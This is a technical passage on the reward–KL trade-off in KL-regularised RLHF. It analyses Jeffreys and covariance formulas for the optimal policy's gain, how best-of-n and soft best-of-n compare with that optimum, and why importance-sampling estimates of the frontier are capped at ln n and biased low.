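Normally distributed rewards are a counterexample to the claim by Monteiro Paes and colleagues that their theorem disproves √KL scaling. They contrast a gain governed by the Jeffreys divergence with one governed by the square root of a KL divergence, but they leave out the factor λ, which also changes along the frontier. Close to the base policy, the Jeffreys divergence is about 2 KL(π_λ‖π0) and λ is about √(Var_π0(r)/(2 KL(π_λ‖π0))), so their product, the gain, is about √(2 Var_π0(r) KL(π_λ‖π0)). This square-root law is the small-KL limit of the identity for every reward that varies, has a finite variance and has a finite Z at some λ.

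Further from the base policy, the shape of the frontier depends on the distribution of rewards. Three cases have simple solutions.

When rewards are normally distributed, the variance V(s) stays at σ² along the path, so the two KL divergences are equal and the square-root law holds exactly at every λ.

Suppose instead that rewards follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the chance of exceeding x is exp(−x). Reweighting by exp(tr) gives another exponential distribution with mean 1/(1 − t). The gain G is therefore t/(1 − t). The log ratio of the new density to the old one is ln(1 − t) + tr, and its average under the new distribution is

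KL(π_λ‖π0) = G − ln(1 + G).

The logarithm soon becomes small relative to G, so the gain grows almost in proportion to the KL. Raising the KL from 8 to 16 nats raises the best gain from 10.4 to 19.0, a factor of 1.82, where a square root would give 1.41. The divergence in the other direction is ln(1 + G) − G/(1 + G). The two divergences sum to G²/(1 + G), and multiplying by λ = (1 + G)/G gives G, as the identity requires.

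For a reward of 0 or 1 with a proportion p of good responses under the base policy, reweighting raises the proportion to

q = p exp(1/λ) / (1 − p + p exp(1/λ)).

Raising the probability of a good response from p to q gives a gain of q − p and requires a KL divergence of q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) nats. Once the KL reaches ln(1/p), every response is good and further divergence can't raise the reward. Any reward with a maximum value levels off in the same way, provided the base policy has a nonzero probability of reaching that maximum.

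The table compares the three frontiers, with gains measured in standard deviations of the reward under the base policy so that the rewards have the same scale.

| KL(π_λ‖π0), nats | Normal | Exponential | Good or bad, 10% good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.141 | 0.148 | 0.150 |
| 0.1 | 0.447 | 0.516 | 0.523 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.15 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 3.51 | 2.84 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 10.44 | 3.00 |

At 0.01 nats, the maximum gains for the three rewards agree to within about 6%. At 8 nats, the maximum gain for the exponential reward is more than three times that for the good-or-bad reward, whose maximum gain stops growing at 2.303 nats.

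So the identity refutes only the claim that the best gain follows √KL for every reward and at every distance from the base. It does not contradict Mroueh's inequality. Whether a real model's frontier looks like a square root depends on the distribution of its rewards. Kwa and colleagues found roughly normal rewards for Llama's texts, which makes something close to a square root plausible for that model and reward model, at least until the KL is large enough for the extreme tail to matter.

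### Two expressions that need only the base policy

Using the Jeffreys formula to forecast the gain would be circular. Both divergences compare π0 with π_λ, and computing them directly requires responses from one of these policies and the exact probabilities of those responses under π_λ. Training produces some other policy, and nobody can inspect that policy to confirm that it has reached π_λ, because the probabilities under π_λ depend on Z. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that this undermines the formula's use for prediction, and their second theorem removes π_λ from it.

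Let w(y) = exp(r(y)/λ)/Z. This is the factor by which the optimal policy multiplies the probability of a response, so an average over π_λ is a weighted average over π0:

E_πλ[r] = E_π0[r w].

The average of w under π0 is 1, because the probabilities under π_λ add up to 1. The gain can therefore be written as E_π0[r w] − E_π0[r] E_π0[w], which is the definition of a covariance:

E_πλ[r] − E_π0[r] = Cov_π0(r, exp(r/λ)/Z).

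In the running example at λ = 0.5, w is 4.509 for a good response and 0.610 for a bad one. The average of r w is 0.1 × 4.509 = 0.451, and subtracting the mean reward of 0.1 gives 0.351 again. For a large λ, w is close to 1 + (r − μ0)/λ, so the covariance is approximately Var_π0(r)/λ, which is the small-budget result.

The same quantities give the drift, E_πλ[r]/λ − ln Z, which is 0.451/0.5 − 0.494 = 0.408 nats in the example. Computing the gain and the KL for a range of λ traces the whole reward–KL frontier, using only averages under the base policy. An exact calculation would still have to cover every possible response, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues call the covariance form computable. The theorem removes the need for a perfectly aligned model, so developers can approximate the averages with responses from the model they already have.

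Developers who start from a KL budget Δ instead of a penalty can use a different expression, which finds the right λ along the way. For any policy π with KL(π‖π0) ≤ Δ, and any λ,

E_π[r] = J(π) + λ KL(π‖π0) ≤ λ ln Z + λΔ,

because no policy scores above λ ln Z on J. Every λ thus gives a ceiling on the expected reward. If the λ is the one at which π_λ spends exactly Δ nats, then λ ln Z + λΔ equals E_πλ[r], so the ceiling is one that a policy actually reaches. It follows that

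highest expected reward within the budget = min over λ > 0 of (λ ln Z + λΔ).

In optimisation theory, this is called a dual formula because it replaces a maximum over policies with a minimum over a single number, λ. With a budget of 0.408 nats in the running example, the ceiling is 0.566 at λ = 1, 0.451 at λ = 0.5 and 0.564 at λ = 0.25. The minimum is 0.451, which matches the optimal policy's 45.1% of good responses. If the budget is above 2.303 nats, the expression keeps falling as λ approaches zero and tends to 1, the maximum reward.

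The search is easy because λ ln Z + λΔ is convex in λ, so any local minimum is also the global one. A badly chosen λ can make the ceiling too high but never too low, as long as Z is exact. When the budget applies to the average KL over many prompts, the formula keeps its form, with ln Z averaged over prompts and one λ for all of them.

Subtracting μ0 and writing t for 1/λ turns the dual formula into a statement about the gain:

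best gain within the budget = min over t > 0 of (Δ + ψ(t))/t.

The proof of the square-root bound minimises the same expression after replacing ψ(t) with σ²t²/2, so all the slack in the bound comes from that replacement. The replacement discards the exact shape of the reward distribution, which leaves Mroueh's formula with one parameter, σ. The dual formula keeps the shape but requires ψ at every strength of reweighting.

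### What happens when a trained policy takes the place of the optimum

Measuring a trained model's two KL divergences from the base policy and multiplying their sum by λ does not break the circle. The result is neither the model's gain nor the limit on it. Suppose training at λ = 0.5 stops early in the running example, when 30% of responses are good. The divergences are 0.154 and 0.116 nats, so the formula gives 0.135, but the gain is 0.2. If training overshoots to 80% good responses, the formula gives 1.254, which is more than any policy could gain, and the actual gain is 0.7.

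The correct expression for an arbitrary policy π comes from averaging the equation for the reward over responses from π. The average of ln(π_λ/π0) under π is KL(π‖π0) − KL(π‖π_λ), so

E_π[r] = λ KL(π‖π0) − λ KL(π‖π_λ) + λ ln Z.

Subtracting the base policy's expected reward gives

E_π[r] − E_π0[r] = λ [KL(π‖π0) + KL(π0‖π_λ) − KL(π‖π_λ)].

For the policy with 30% good responses, KL(π‖π_λ) is 0.048 nats, and 0.5 × (0.154 + 0.294 − 0.048) = 0.2. Setting π = π_λ makes the last term zero and restores the Jeffreys formula. Perlaza (2026), in *Corrections to "The Method of Gaps"*, gives an equivalent formula with four KL terms for the difference in expected loss between any two distributions. (The correction in the title concerns a different lemma.)

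The last term, multiplied by λ, is how far π falls short of π_λ on J. The policy with 80% good responses scores 0.128 lower on J than π_λ even though its expected reward is higher, because the penalty of 0.5 per nat for its extra divergence from the reference policy exceeds the extra reward.

A shortfall in reward needs a comparison at equal drift. Choose λ so that KL(π_λ‖π0) equals KL(π‖π0). The penalties are then the same, and

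E_πλ[r] − E_π[r] = λ KL(π‖π_λ).

At equal drift, the vertical distance between a trained policy and the frontier is exactly λ times its divergence from the optimal policy.

Both policies above lie on the frontier, because they change only the proportion of good responses, and each is optimal for some other λ. Policies fall below the frontier when some of their KL comes from changes that don't affect the reward. Suppose half of the base policy's responses, good and bad alike, are formal in tone, and training produces a policy that is always formal and gives 30% good responses. Its gain is still 0.2, but the change of tone adds ln 2 = 0.693 nats, bringing its total drift to 0.847 nats. The optimal policy with the same drift has λ = 0.363 and gives good responses 63.6% of the time, for a gain of 0.536. The trained policy's divergence from this optimal policy is 0.925 nats, and 0.363 × 0.925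 = 0.336, which is the difference between the two gains.

Developers cannot compute KL(π‖π_λ) for a single trained model, again because of Z. They can compare two checkpoints trained on the same reward and penalty, since ln Z cancels:

J(π1) − J(π2) = λ [KL(π2‖π_λ) − KL(π1‖π_λ)].

Developers can measure every term on the left from samples. If one checkpoint scores 0.1 higher on J than another at λ = 0.5, its divergence from the optimal policy is 0.2 nats smaller. A training curve of J therefore shows how much closer the model has moved to π_λ. To calculate the remaining divergence, developers also need λ ln Z, which they can estimate only from the base policy.

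Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, uses the shortfall on J as one measure of how well RLHF learns from comparisons. The policy there is perfectly optimised for an estimated reward, so the shortfall, λ KL(π‖π_λ), comes entirely from estimation error. Kang argues that this is a strict standard, because the shortfall is zero only if the policy matches π_λ on essentially every prompt. Kang also studies an alternative that requires only that the estimated reward rank the best response first. In the running example, an estimate that doubles every reward ranks all responses correctly, but at λ = 0.5 it leads to 85.8% good responses and a score on J that is 0.181 below the maximum.

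### When the expressions hold

Monteiro Paes and colleagues say that their first theorem places no restriction on the distribution of the reward. But it assumes that the optimal policy exists, which requires a finite Z. For the exponential reward with mean 1, Z is infinite whenever λ is 1 or less. The objective J then has no maximum, because policies can make it arbitrarily large. For the heavy-tailed rewards of Kwa and colleagues, this happens at every λ, and the dual formula correctly gives an infinite ceiling for every budget. Monteiro Paes and colleagues do state the finiteness conditions for their estimates from samples.

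A language model with a length limit has finitely many possible responses, so Z is always finite. A milder form of the problem remains if rewards look exponential over most of their range. In that case, below the critical λ, Z and therefore the gain depend mainly on the few highest-scoring responses the model could write.

The formulas also apply only to one objective. With another divergence in the penalty, some other function of π_λ/π0 would replace the log ratio, and the subtraction would no longer produce a Jeffreys divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave such penalties to future work. Adding terms to the objective also changes the best policy. Ouyang and colleagues mixed pretraining updates into the training of InstructGPT, so π_λ is not the right standard for that version of the model.

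Finally, the Jeffreys formula assumes that the same reward is used for training and scoring. The proof replaces the reward with a log ratio of policies, and only the training reward has that relation to π_λ. The covariance form also covers the case where developers train on r and score with another reward r′. The change in the expected value of r′ is then Cov_π0(r′, exp(r/λ)/Z), which, unlike a Jeffreys divergence, can be negative.

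## Theory comparing best-of-n with the optimum

Nobody can run the optimal policy π_λ, but anyone with the base model and the reward model can run best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of n base responses and needs no training. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* that developers only have to update the reward model if preferences change. Because the reward gain from best-of-n is attainable, the reward–KL frontier must be at least that high at the KL divergence best-of-n reaches. How much higher the frontier lies depends on how rewards are distributed under the base policy.

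### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Mroueh derives the KL divergence of best-of-n by replacing rewards with exponential random variables. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the responses, so any increasing transformation of the reward leaves its choice unchanged. Matching quantiles gives an increasing function that turns an exponential variable with mean 1 into a reward with the same distribution as the base policy's. The same function turns the largest of n independent exponentials into the reward of the best of n responses, so it is enough to compare the largest exponential with a single one.

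A single exponential has density e^(−x). All n of them fall below x with probability (1 − e^(−x))^n, and differentiating gives the density of the largest, n(1 − e^(−x))^(n−1) e^(−x). The ratio of the two densities is

n u^(n−1), where u = 1 − e^(−x).

Here u is the quantile of the response, the share of base responses that score lower. Write π_n for the best-of-n policy. Its KL from the base is the average of ln n + (n − 1) ln u over its own responses. For those responses u is distributed like the largest of n uniform random numbers, whose logarithm averages −1/n. So

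KL(π_n‖π0) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This KL divergence is 0.19 nats at n = 2, 1.40 at n = 10 and 5.91 at n = 1,000, regardless of the model or reward. For large n it is close to ln n − 1, so reaching a divergence of Δ nats takes about e^(Δ+1) draws per answer. Matching the KL targets of 6 and 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues set would take about 1,100 and 60,000 draws per answer, respectively.

The formula is exact if rewards under the base policy vary continuously and no two responses share a reward. Otherwise the function that turns exponentials into rewards maps many values of E to the same reward. By the data-processing inequality, merging values can lower a KL divergence but not raise it, so the formula becomes an upper bound. This is always the case for a language model with a length limit, because it has finitely many responses.

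Many papers nevertheless used it as an equality until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) disproved the equality in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. They proved the upper bound for finitely many responses with distinct rewards. Mroueh extended it to rewards with ties, provided that best-of-n preserves the base policy's relative proportions among responses with equal rewards. Breaking ties at random satisfies this condition.

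### When the formula overstates the drift

When rewards are distinct, Beirami and colleagues show that the formula exceeds the true KL by at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two draws from the base policy are the same response. At n = 10, the error stays below 0.01 nats if that probability is below 1 in 18,000. Long, open-ended responses should meet this condition easily, but short factual answers may not. When Google's Gemma 9B model answered prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already well above their better estimates of the KL at around n = 20. The formula keeps growing with n, but the true KL cannot exceed ln(1/ε), where ε is the probability that the base policy gives the top-scoring response.

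They propose using the base probability of the response that best-of-n returns to estimate the KL divergence. They conjecture that this estimate is never too low on average, and tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical tests support this, but they have no proof. The estimator accounts for repeated responses but not for ties in reward between different responses, which their assumption of distinct rewards excludes.

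Ties are unavoidable when the reward is a correctness check. In the running example, best-of-4 gives a good response 34.4% of the time. Its true KL is 0.217 nats, but the formula gives 0.636. With a 0-or-1 reward, best-of-n and the optimal policy both change only the proportion of good responses, so best-of-n lies exactly on the frontier at its true KL. If best-of-4 were plotted at 0.636 nats, it would seem to achieve only about half of the available gain, because the best possible policy at that KL gives a good response 55.4% of the time. For this reason, Beirami and colleagues say that published trade-off curves based on the formula are conservative.

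### Distance from the frontier

When rewards are continuous, the formula is exact and best-of-n can fall below the frontier. The following figures are calculated directly, not taken from a paper. They use the expected value of the largest of n draws and the frontiers for normal rewards (σ = 1) and exponential rewards (mean 1).

| n | KL(π_n‖π0), nats | Normal: best-of-n | Normal: optimum | Exponential: best-of-n | Exponential: optimum |
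|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.67 | 1.93 | 2.71 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 6.49 | 8.12 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 4.05 | 8.79 | 10.67 |

With normal rewards, best-of-n achieves 92% of the best possible gain at the same KL when n = 10 and 95% when n = 10,000. It falls slightly short because it narrows the distribution of rewards as well as shifting it. The optimal policy keeps a standard deviation of 1, but best-of-1,000 reduces it to about 0.35. A normal distribution with the same mean as best-of-1,000 and a standard deviation of 1 would have a KL about 0.66 nats smaller.

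With exponential rewards, best-of-n achieves only 71% of the best gain at n = 10 and 80% at n = 1,000. The density ratio n u^(n−1) never exceeds n, so best-of-n can make a response at most n times as probable as under the base policy, while the optimal policy has no such cap. At 5.91 nats, 19% of the optimal policy's responses score above 15. The base policy reaches that level about three times in ten million, and best-of-1,000 reaches it at most about three times in ten thousand.

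*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves that best-of-n is exactly optimal for certain continuous rewards. Under the base policy, such a reward must equal a ceiling b minus an exponentially distributed amount with some mean s. The quantile of a response is then u = exp((r − b)/s), so the best-of-n weighting n u^(n−1) is proportional to exp((n − 1)r/s), which is the weighting of the optimal policy with λ = s/(n − 1). This reward distribution is the mirror image of the exponential one in the table, with its long tail on the low side. With d equally likely responses in place of a continuum, best-of-n and the optimum differ by about n/(8(n − 2)d²) nats, or 0.000016 for n = 10 and d = 100.

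Best-of-n is therefore close to optimal when the probability of a high reward falls off quickly, and far from optimal when a few rare responses score far above the rest. For the heavy-tailed rewards of Kwa and colleagues, the frontier is infinite at every positive KL budget, while best-of-n has a finite gain as long as the base policy's average reward is finite. Rewards for their Llama texts looked roughly normal, so the normal columns are more relevant there.

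### Long responses and asymptotic equivalence

To explain why best-of-n performs so well in experiments, Yang and colleagues proved that it matches the optimum in the limit of long responses. They assume that the base policy draws each of the m tokens in a response independently from one fixed distribution p, and that the reward is a sum of token scores. The number of sampled responses, n, must grow exponentially with length, as n = exp(mδ), which allows a KL divergence from the base policy of about δ nats per token. Then KL(π_n‖π_λ)/m tends to zero, where π_n is the best-of-n policy and π_λ is the optimal policy with a KL budget of mδ, and the two policies' average rewards per token converge.

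Under these assumptions, the reward depends only on the proportions of each token in the response. By Sanov's theorem, the base policy writes a response with proportions close to φ with a probability of roughly exp(−m KL(φ‖p)). A set of exp(mδ) draws will therefore include proportions with a KL of up to δ, but not much rarer ones. Best-of-n selects the highest reward among these, which is the same problem the optimal policy solves when it maximises the reward with δ nats per token. Yang and colleagues found that the average proportions under best-of-n were already very close to the optimal ones in an example with three possible tokens, responses of 10 tokens and about three draws.

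The theorem concerns the divergence per token. Yang and colleagues also describe the total divergence between the two policies as vanishingly small, but that doesn't follow from the theorem. When the two policies have equal drift, the total divergence is the shortfall in reward divided by λ. For the normal rewards in the table, that is 0.23 nats at n = 10, 0.67 at n = 1,000 and 0.81 at n = 10,000. If every token added an independent normal amount to the reward and n grew as exp(mδ), the total divergence would keep rising, roughly as half the logarithm of m.

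The number of draws required also limits where the theorem applies in practice. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token response needs about 22,000 draws and a 500-token response needs about 5 × 10^21. If developers instead fix n at 10 as responses get longer, best-of-n would level off at about 92% of the best possible gain, because a sum of many independent token scores is close to normal.

Real language models choose each token based on the previous ones. Yang and colleagues had left open whether the equivalence holds under this dependence. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* shows that it does when the output is a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one, and the reward is a sum of scores for adjacent pairs of states. The argument uses the frequencies of transitions between states instead of token frequencies. As before, n grows as exp(mδ),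 and only the divergence per step vanishes.

The Markov assumption can formally describe a model with a finite context window, because a state can include the last several tokens. But the number of states then grows exponentially with the length of the window, and the limit is informative only for responses long enough to contain the relevant transitions many times. The assumption that the reward is a sum of local scores seems harder to satisfy. It holds for a penalty on repeated words, but generally not for a reward model that judges whether a whole answer is correct or helpful.

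Yang and colleagues also compared the two policies numerically, without long sequences. When they drew the base distribution and the reward at random over more than 1,000 possible outcomes, the total KL(π_n‖π_λ) never exceeded 0.01 nats for any n up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 outcomes, it stayed below 0.5 nats. Their choice of reward may explain much of this agreement. The reward is the logarithm of a probability under a second distribution, q. If they generated q in a common way, by drawing a uniform number for each outcome and dividing by the total, the reward would have almost exactly the distribution for which best-of-n is optimal, because the logarithm of a uniform number is minus an exponential variable. Results from random rewards of this kind are weak evidence about learned reward models.

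For a finite number of draws, Mroueh gives a bound that assumes rewards between −M and M and an optimal policy with a KL of ln n:

KL(π_n‖π_λ) ≤ √(2π) (M/λ) (e^(2M/λ) − 1)/√n.

Mroueh's bound doesn't establish that best-of-n is close to the optimal policy. Despite the division by √n, the right-hand side grows with n because λ falls. The optimal policy can multiply a response's probability by at most e^(2M/λ), and this factor must be at least n for the KL to reach ln n. A much simpler bound is tighter for every n above 1. Best-of-n stays within the KL budget and two expected rewards differ by at most 2M, so KL(π_n‖π_λ) ≤ 2M/λ. At n = 100, Mroueh's bound is at least 12 times as large as this one.

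### Win rate

Best-of-n comes much closer to the optimum if the goal is to beat the base policy often, by any margin. A policy's win rate is the probability that its response scores higher than a base response to the same prompt, with a tie counted as half a win. For continuous rewards, a response at quantile u of the base policy's rewards beats a base response with probability u. So maximising the win rate is the same as maximising a reward that is uniform between 0 and 1 under the base policy, whatever the tails of the original reward.

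Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, derive the policy with the highest win rate at each KL and find that best-of-n comes close to it. The win rate of best-of-n is n/(n + 1), since each of n + 1 independent draws is equally likely to be the best and n of them belong to best-of-n. The optimum reweights the base policy by exp(u/λ). Calculating both at equal KL gives:

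| n | KL(π_n‖π0), nats | Win rate of best-of-n | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 90.91% | 90.95% |

Monteiro Paes and colleagues object that this result concerns win rate, while developers usually maximise expected reward, and that it assumes continuous models and rewards. The first objection matters for rewards with long upper tails. With exponential rewards, best-of-10 has almost the highest possible win rate but only 71% of the highest possible reward gain, because a win counts the same whatever its margin. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the reward–KL frontier without assuming continuity, but they have only experimental evidence that best-of-n follows it.

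The second objection concerns discrete models, for which Beirami and colleagues prove that n/(n + 1) is only an upper bound on the win rate. They give an example with three responses, which have probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Best-of-n and the optimal policies assign noticeably different probabilities to these responses, but their curves of win rate against KL nearly coincide.

They also analyse a method that keeps drawing responses until one reaches a fixed reward threshold. If a base response reaches the threshold with probability w, this method has a KL of ln(1/w), a win rate of 1 − w/2 for continuous rewards, and an average of 1/w draws. Best-of-n wins more often at the same KL. At 1.40 nats, best-of-10 wins 90.9% of the time and the threshold method 87.7%. The threshold method uses computation more efficiently, however, needing only about four draws on average at that KL. With an average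 of ten draws, it wins 95% of the time at 2.30 nats.

### Softening the choice

Soft best-of-n also draws n responses but chooses response y_i with probability proportional to exp(r(y_i)/λ). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Mayrink Verdun, Oesterling et al., 2025) introduced it as a way to approximate π_λ without training. As λ approaches zero, it becomes ordinary best-of-n, and for very large λ, it is nearly the same as drawing one response from the base policy. At a fixed λ, it converges to π_λ as n grows.

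In the running example with λ = 0.5, soft best-of-n gives good responses 25.4% of the time at n = 4, 35.5% at n = 10 and 44.1% at n = 100, approaching the optimal 45.1%. A smaller λ requires more draws, because π_λ then puts more probability on responses that a small sample is likely to miss. Mayrink Verdun and colleagues plot an example in which ordinary best-of-n stays far from the frontier until n is around 50, while soft best-of-n comes close to it with fewer draws if λ is large enough. Like any method that returns one of n base draws, soft best-of-n can make a response at most n times as probable as it is under the base model.

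*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* bounds the regret of both methods, meaning how much lower their expected reward is than that of a policy that always gives a top-scoring response. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R, and let C be 1 divided by the probability that the base policy gives a top-scoring response. If the reward used for selection is accurate,

regret of best-of-n ≤ 2R √(½ ln(1 + (C − 1)/n)),

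and the bound for soft best-of-n is larger by λ ln C. The extra term reflects the chance of passing over the best response in the sample. These bounds can be very loose. In the running example C is 10, and at n = 100 the bound for ordinary best-of-n is 0.415, while the true regret is 0.00003.

Softening can help if the reward used for selection contains errors. Both bounds then gain a term that grows with the error. For ordinary best-of-n, this term depends on the largest error on any response, however rare. For soft best-of-n, it depends on an average of the squared error under the base policy, with extra weight on large errors, which can be much smaller. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* gives a condition under which this reduction outweighs the extra λ ln C. A smaller upper bound does not guarantee smaller regret, but in a small experiment in the same paper, with a 1-billion-parameter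 model and a weak reward model, softening reduced the loss of quality at large n.

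## Estimating the achievable gain from the base model alone

Best-of-n gives a lower bound on the reward–KL frontier. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also use scored responses from the base policy, but they estimate the whole frontier before any training. Their estimates become exact as the number of responses goes to infinity. With n responses per prompt, however, the estimated KL divergence can't exceed ln n, and the estimates become unreliable well below that limit.

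### From scores to a frontier

The method starts from the covariance form of the gain, which involves only averages under the base policy, and replaces each of those averages with an average over a sample:

1. Draw n responses to a prompt from π0 and score them, which gives rewards r_1, …, r_n with mean r̄.
2. Choose a λ and give each response the weight exp(r_i/λ). The average weight, Ẑ, estimates the partition function Z.
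3. Divide each weight by the sum of all n weights. The results are shares s_1, …, s_n that add up to 1.
4. Estimate the gain as Σ s_i r_i − r̄.
5. Estimate KL(π_λ‖π0) as (Σ s_i r_i)/λ − ln Ẑ.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for other values of λ, using the same responses.
7. At each λ, average the gains and the KLs over prompts, and plot one average against the other.

Statisticians call this self-normalised importance sampling. Importance sampling reweights samples from one distribution to estimate averages under another, and the self-normalised version divides the weights by their sum.

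Suppose six responses to a prompt score −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0, 1 and 2, so their mean is 0. At λ = 1 the weights are 0.22, 0.37, 0.61, 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Their average is Ẑ = 2.051, and the response that scored 2 has 60% of the total. The reweighted mean, and therefore the estimated gain, is 1.340. The estimated KL is 1.340 − ln 2.051 = 0.622 nats. Other values of λ give the rest of the curve:

| λ | Estimated gain | Estimated KL, nats | Share of the best response |
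|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.745 | 0.187 | 37.6% |
| 1 | 1.340 | 0.622 | 60.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.829 | 1.297 | 85.9% |
| 0.25 | 1.981 | 1.698 | 98.2% |
| towards 0 | 2 | 1.792 | 100% |

The shares must be computed separately for each prompt, because pooling the responses would shift weight towards easy prompts, which a policy can't do. At λ = 0.01, a score of 8 has a weight of exp(800), which is too large for ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Subtracting the highest score from every score before exponentiating avoids the overflow and leaves the shares unchanged, but the highest score divided by λ must then be added back to ln Ẑ to get the correct KL.

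### The consistency proof and the convergence tests

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that both estimators are consistent, meaning they converge in probability to the true values as n goes to infinity. The proof assumes that Z and the averages of |r| and |r| exp(r/λ) under the base policy are finite. Each sample average then converges by the law of large numbers, and so do the estimators, because they are continuous functions of those averages.

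The proof gives no error bound for any finite n. Its conditions hold for every language model with a length limit, at every λ, so meeting them doesn't show whether 100 responses are enough for a given λ or a billion are too few.

Experiments on two tasks tested how many responses are enough in practice. The safety task used BeaverTails, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, with the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr as the base model. The summarisation task used Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, with the 1-billion-parameter model Pythia. The estimates used sample sizes from 10 to 10,000 responses per prompt and penalties from λ = 0.05 to 5.

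The gain estimates typically settled with fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt, and the KL estimates behaved similarly. Both settled more slowly at small λ, where a few high-scoring responses have most of the weight. With 10 or 100 responses, the estimated frontier was systematically too low and ended too early. They conclude that about 1,000 responses are sufficient, since the curves for 1,000 and 10,000 nearly overlapped over most of the KL range. They drew their final frontier with 10,000 responses per prompt, varying λ from 0.01 to 10.

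These tests compare estimates with those from larger samples because the true values are unknown. Agreement between sample sizes is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because an estimate that depends on the highest score in the sample changes slowly even when it is far from the true value. For normal rewards, increasing the sample size n from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the average highest score only from 3.24 to 3.85 standard deviations above the mean. The true gain at λ = σ/10, where σ is the standard deviation, is 10 standard deviations.

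### The ceiling at ln n

The following argument is a direct derivation, not one that Monteiro Paes and colleagues give. By the definition of the shares, ln(n s_i) = r_i/λ − ln Ẑ. Averaging this over the responses, with the shares as weights, gives the KL estimate of step 5:

estimated KL = Σ s_i ln(n s_i) = ln n − (−Σ s_i ln s_i).

The estimate is therefore the KL divergence of the shares from equal shares of 1/n. The term in brackets is the entropy of the shares, which is never negative, so the estimate can't exceed ln n. It equals ln n only when one response has all the weight. For the six scores in the example, the maximum is ln 6 = 1.792 nats.

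For n = 10,000 the KL ceiling is 9.21 nats. The largest KL is 9.14 nats on the published BeaverTails frontier and 7.96 on the TL;DR frontier. For n = 1,000 the ceiling is 6.91 nats, so the curve for 1,000 responses can't cover the last 2.2 nats of the BeaverTails curve.

As λ shrinks, the estimated gain approaches the highest score in the sample minus the mean score. Best-of-n on the same n responses has exactly this gain, so near the ceiling the estimated frontier and best-of-n must agree on the reward for any base policy and reward model. Their agreement there is therefore not evidence that best-of-n is close to optimal.

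The estimated KL at that end is also too high for best-of-n. Best-of-10,000 has a KL from the base of at most 8.21 nats, but the estimated curve reaches the same expected gain only at 9.21 nats. So best-of-10,000 lies above the estimated curve on average, in the region that Monteiro Paes and colleagues shade as unachievable.

The estimated frontier is too low on average at every KL budget and every n, except where it is exact. This follows from the dual formula, which gives the highest expected reward within a budget Δ as the minimum over λ of λ ln Z + λΔ. The estimate replaces ln Z with ln Ẑ, computed from the sample. The average of Ẑ over repeated samples is Z, but the logarithm is concave, so the average of ln Ẑ is at most ln Z. Taking the minimum over λ separately for each sample can only lower the average further. With many prompts and a shared λ, the same argument applies to the average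 of ln Ẑ over prompts.

Adding prompts doesn't remove this bias, because the bias pushes the estimates for all prompts in the same direction. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compute their 95% confidence bands by bootstrapping, which resamples the data they already have. Such bands show random scatter but not the effect of responses missing from the sample.

The average estimated gain equals the true gain of soft best-of-n, which picks response i from the n responses with probability s_i. In the running example at λ = 0.5, this gain rises from 0.255 at n = 10 to 0.341 at n = 100, close to the optimal policy's 0.351.

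For rewards without a maximum, the bias is still substantial at the ceiling. The table compares the average gain at the end of the estimated curve with the best possible gain at the same KL, for normal rewards (σ = 1) and exponential rewards (mean 1).

| n | Ceiling, nats | Normal: estimate | Normal: true | Exponential: estimate | Exponential: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 1.93 | 3.89 |
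| 100 | 4.61 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 4.19 | 6.64 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 6.49 | 9.23 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 8.79 | 11.76 |

At n = 10,000 the estimate is about 10% too low for normal rewards and 25% too low for exponential ones. The error is larger if we treat the estimate as the gain at a particular λ. On BeaverTails, for example, the estimated frontier has a maximum gain of 2.764. If rewards for each prompt were normal, this would imply a standard deviation of about 0.72, and the optimal policy at λ = 0.01 would be about 2,600 nats from the base. Real rewards can't stay normal that far into the tail, but we clearly can't learn much about that policy from the estimate of 9.14 nats.

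By the same rough calculation, 1,000 responses should be enough on TL;DR. The maximum gain there is 0.387 and the implied standard deviation is about 0.10, so the KL is only about 2 nats at λ = 0.05, the smallest penalty in the convergence tests. On BeaverTails, 1,000 responses should be enough at λ = 0.5, where the KL would be about 1 nat, but not at λ = 0.05, where it would be over 100 nats.

The ceiling is hard to avoid by switching estimators. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) studies lower bounds on KL(p‖q) computed from N samples of q with full knowledge of p. A bound that holds with high confidence for every pair of distributions will almost always be below ln N. The proof uses a mixture that draws from p with probability 1/N and from q otherwise. KL(p‖mixture) is at most ln N nats, but N samples from the mixture have at least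 a one-in-four chance of including none drawn from p. In that case, they are indistinguishable from samples of q.

The theorem doesn't cover alignment exactly, because developers can also compute the probability of any response under the base policy, and because π_λ depends on the base policy instead of being known in advance. But the same difficulty arises, since an average of exponentials such as Z may depend mostly on events so rare that the sample contains none of them. McAllester and Stratos note that assumptions about the distributions could permit larger bounds.

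### How many responses a given KL requires

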